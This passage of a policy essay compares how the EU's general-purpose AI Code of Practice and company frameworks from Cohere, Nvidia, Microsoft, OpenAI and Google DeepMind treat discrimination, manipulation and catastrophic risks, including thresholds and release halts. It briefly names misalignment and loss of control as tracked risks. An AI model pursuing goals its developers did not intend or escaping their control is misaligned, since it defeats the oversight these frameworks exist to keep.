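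Second, they measured opinions. People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a tester who spends a week on bias can't spend that week on biological risks. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overgeneralizes from the result when it says people should assume such claims of distraction are false. Hoes was more careful in a statement published by the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

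### Discrimination in the EU Code

The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice also had to decide whether to list discrimination alongside weapons. In the third draft, published in March 2025, they moved discrimination from the list of risks that companies must assess to an optional list, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. The optional list also included risks to the environment, the financial system and democratic processes. The draft kept only four risks compulsory, the same four that every signatory must assess now.

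The drafters seem to have reasoned that systemic risks must come from "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This makes some sense, because a model does not have to be advanced to discriminate. In the hiring experiments by Gao and colleagues, the oldest model and a small one both showed bias. But a popular model can spread the same bias across many employers, even if it is not among the most advanced.

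The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), whose researchers had also commented on Cohere's framework, challenged the drafters on legal grounds. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that Recital 110 of the Act names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. This supports CDT's reading but does not settle the matter, because a recital explains a law's purpose and does not impose a duty by itself.

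Civil society groups also appealed to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible, in a letter that CDT published, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). They objected to making it voluntary to assess child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and other risks to fundamental rights. Cohere lists child sexual abuse material in its harm table, so on that point its framework was closer than the draft to what the groups wanted.

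Hugging Face, which hosts open models, took a third position in the dispute, arguing that a compulsory list of risks could be too long as well as too short. In *EU AI Act* (2025), it complained that the drafters had written two of the "most problematic" categories of systemic risk into the list, which might disadvantage smaller developers.

The final Code kept the same four compulsory risks. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that during the drafting, industry groups considered the text too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had given in too much to technology companies.

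CDT and its allies wanted discrimination added to the compulsory list alongside weapons, not in place of them, so their argument supports a framework like Nvidia's and gives little support to Cohere's. The addition would also have given job applicants only limited protection. In the third draft, 16 of the 18 commitments, including all those on safety and security, applied only to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. An employer could still have screened applicants with a smaller model outside those rules.

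### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies with narrower frameworks also disagree about which harms count as ordinary. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which METR lists in version 3.0 of the company's framework alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

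Persuasion is a hard case because it fits some of the Frontier Model Forum's conditions for extreme risk better than others. A campaign that changes a national election result could be severe and hard to reverse. But propaganda usually works gradually, which may give a company time to detect and stop it. It can also be hard to show how much a model added to what human propagandists could already do.

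Microsoft's approach falls between the other two. In February 2026, after the EU had finalised its Code, it added harmful manipulation and loss of control to its list. Neither has a threshold yet, because Microsoft is still researching how to test for these risks and what level of each would be acceptable. In the meantime, it prohibits people from using its generative AI services to intentionally misinform or manipulate others, partly because it thinks persuasion risks often depend on how someone deploys a model.

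Google DeepMind and Microsoft both added risks to their frameworks without having to weaken their existing thresholds. Google DeepMind kept its framework centred on critical capability levels, its name for capability thresholds, when it added manipulation. Microsoft kept detailed thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy when it added its two new domains. However, both companies were adding large-scale risks, so these two cases are only indirect evidence about adding harms such as biased hiring.

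### Three questions for Cohere, Nvidia and Microsoft

Readers can ask three questions to check whether a broad framework still contains a commitment on catastrophic risk. Microsoft keeps its frontier framework separate from its policies on ordinary harms, which makes it a useful comparison.

| Question | Cohere | Nvidia | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company name a catastrophic domain? | No, although it covers malware | Yes, including CBRN and cyber offence | Yes, including CBRN and offensive cyber operations |
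| Does the domain have its own threshold? | No | No | Yes for CBRN, cyber operations and autonomy; no for loss of control and manipulation |
| Does crossing the threshold require a halt? | No threshold to cross | No threshold to cross; a pause "when necessary" | Yes, if Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce the risk |

Of the risks Cohere covers, malware is the closest to a catastrophic one. Cohere describes the possible harm as widespread financial loss, identity theft and psychological harm. This could be severe, though it need not resemble an attack on a power grid. Cohere sets no separate limit for malware, so counting it as catastrophic would change only the first answer.

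Nvidia passes the first question but fails the second. It could set a threshold for CBRN weapons and still keep discrimination on its list of risks. For example, it could require its ethics committee to refuse to release a model if novices using it planned attacks much better than novices with only internet access. It would also have to apply that rule to models less capable than the leading ones, since its current definition of a frontier model excludes them.

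Microsoft rates each model as low, medium, high or critical in three domains. A model rates high for CBRN if it meaningfully helps someone with a general scientific education develop and deliver a known weapon, or helps an expert with a new one. Microsoft must then apply safeguards and test again, and it may release the model only if the rating falls to medium or low.

Microsoft's answers still leave room for judgement. It sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful" help, and its baseline moves, so the same ability could get a lower rating later. Executives also make the final decision on release. But an outsider who saw the test results could at least argue that a model had crossed a stated line.

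Microsoft handles harms such as unfair hiring outside its frontier framework. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a "sensitive use" review for systems that might directly deny someone a job, housing, insurance or healthcare. The company's general rules also add safeguards for higher-risk uses, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Under the frontier framework, Microsoft documents a model's remaining risks of bias and discrimination, but expects whoever deploys the model, such as a business building its own product on it, to test it further.
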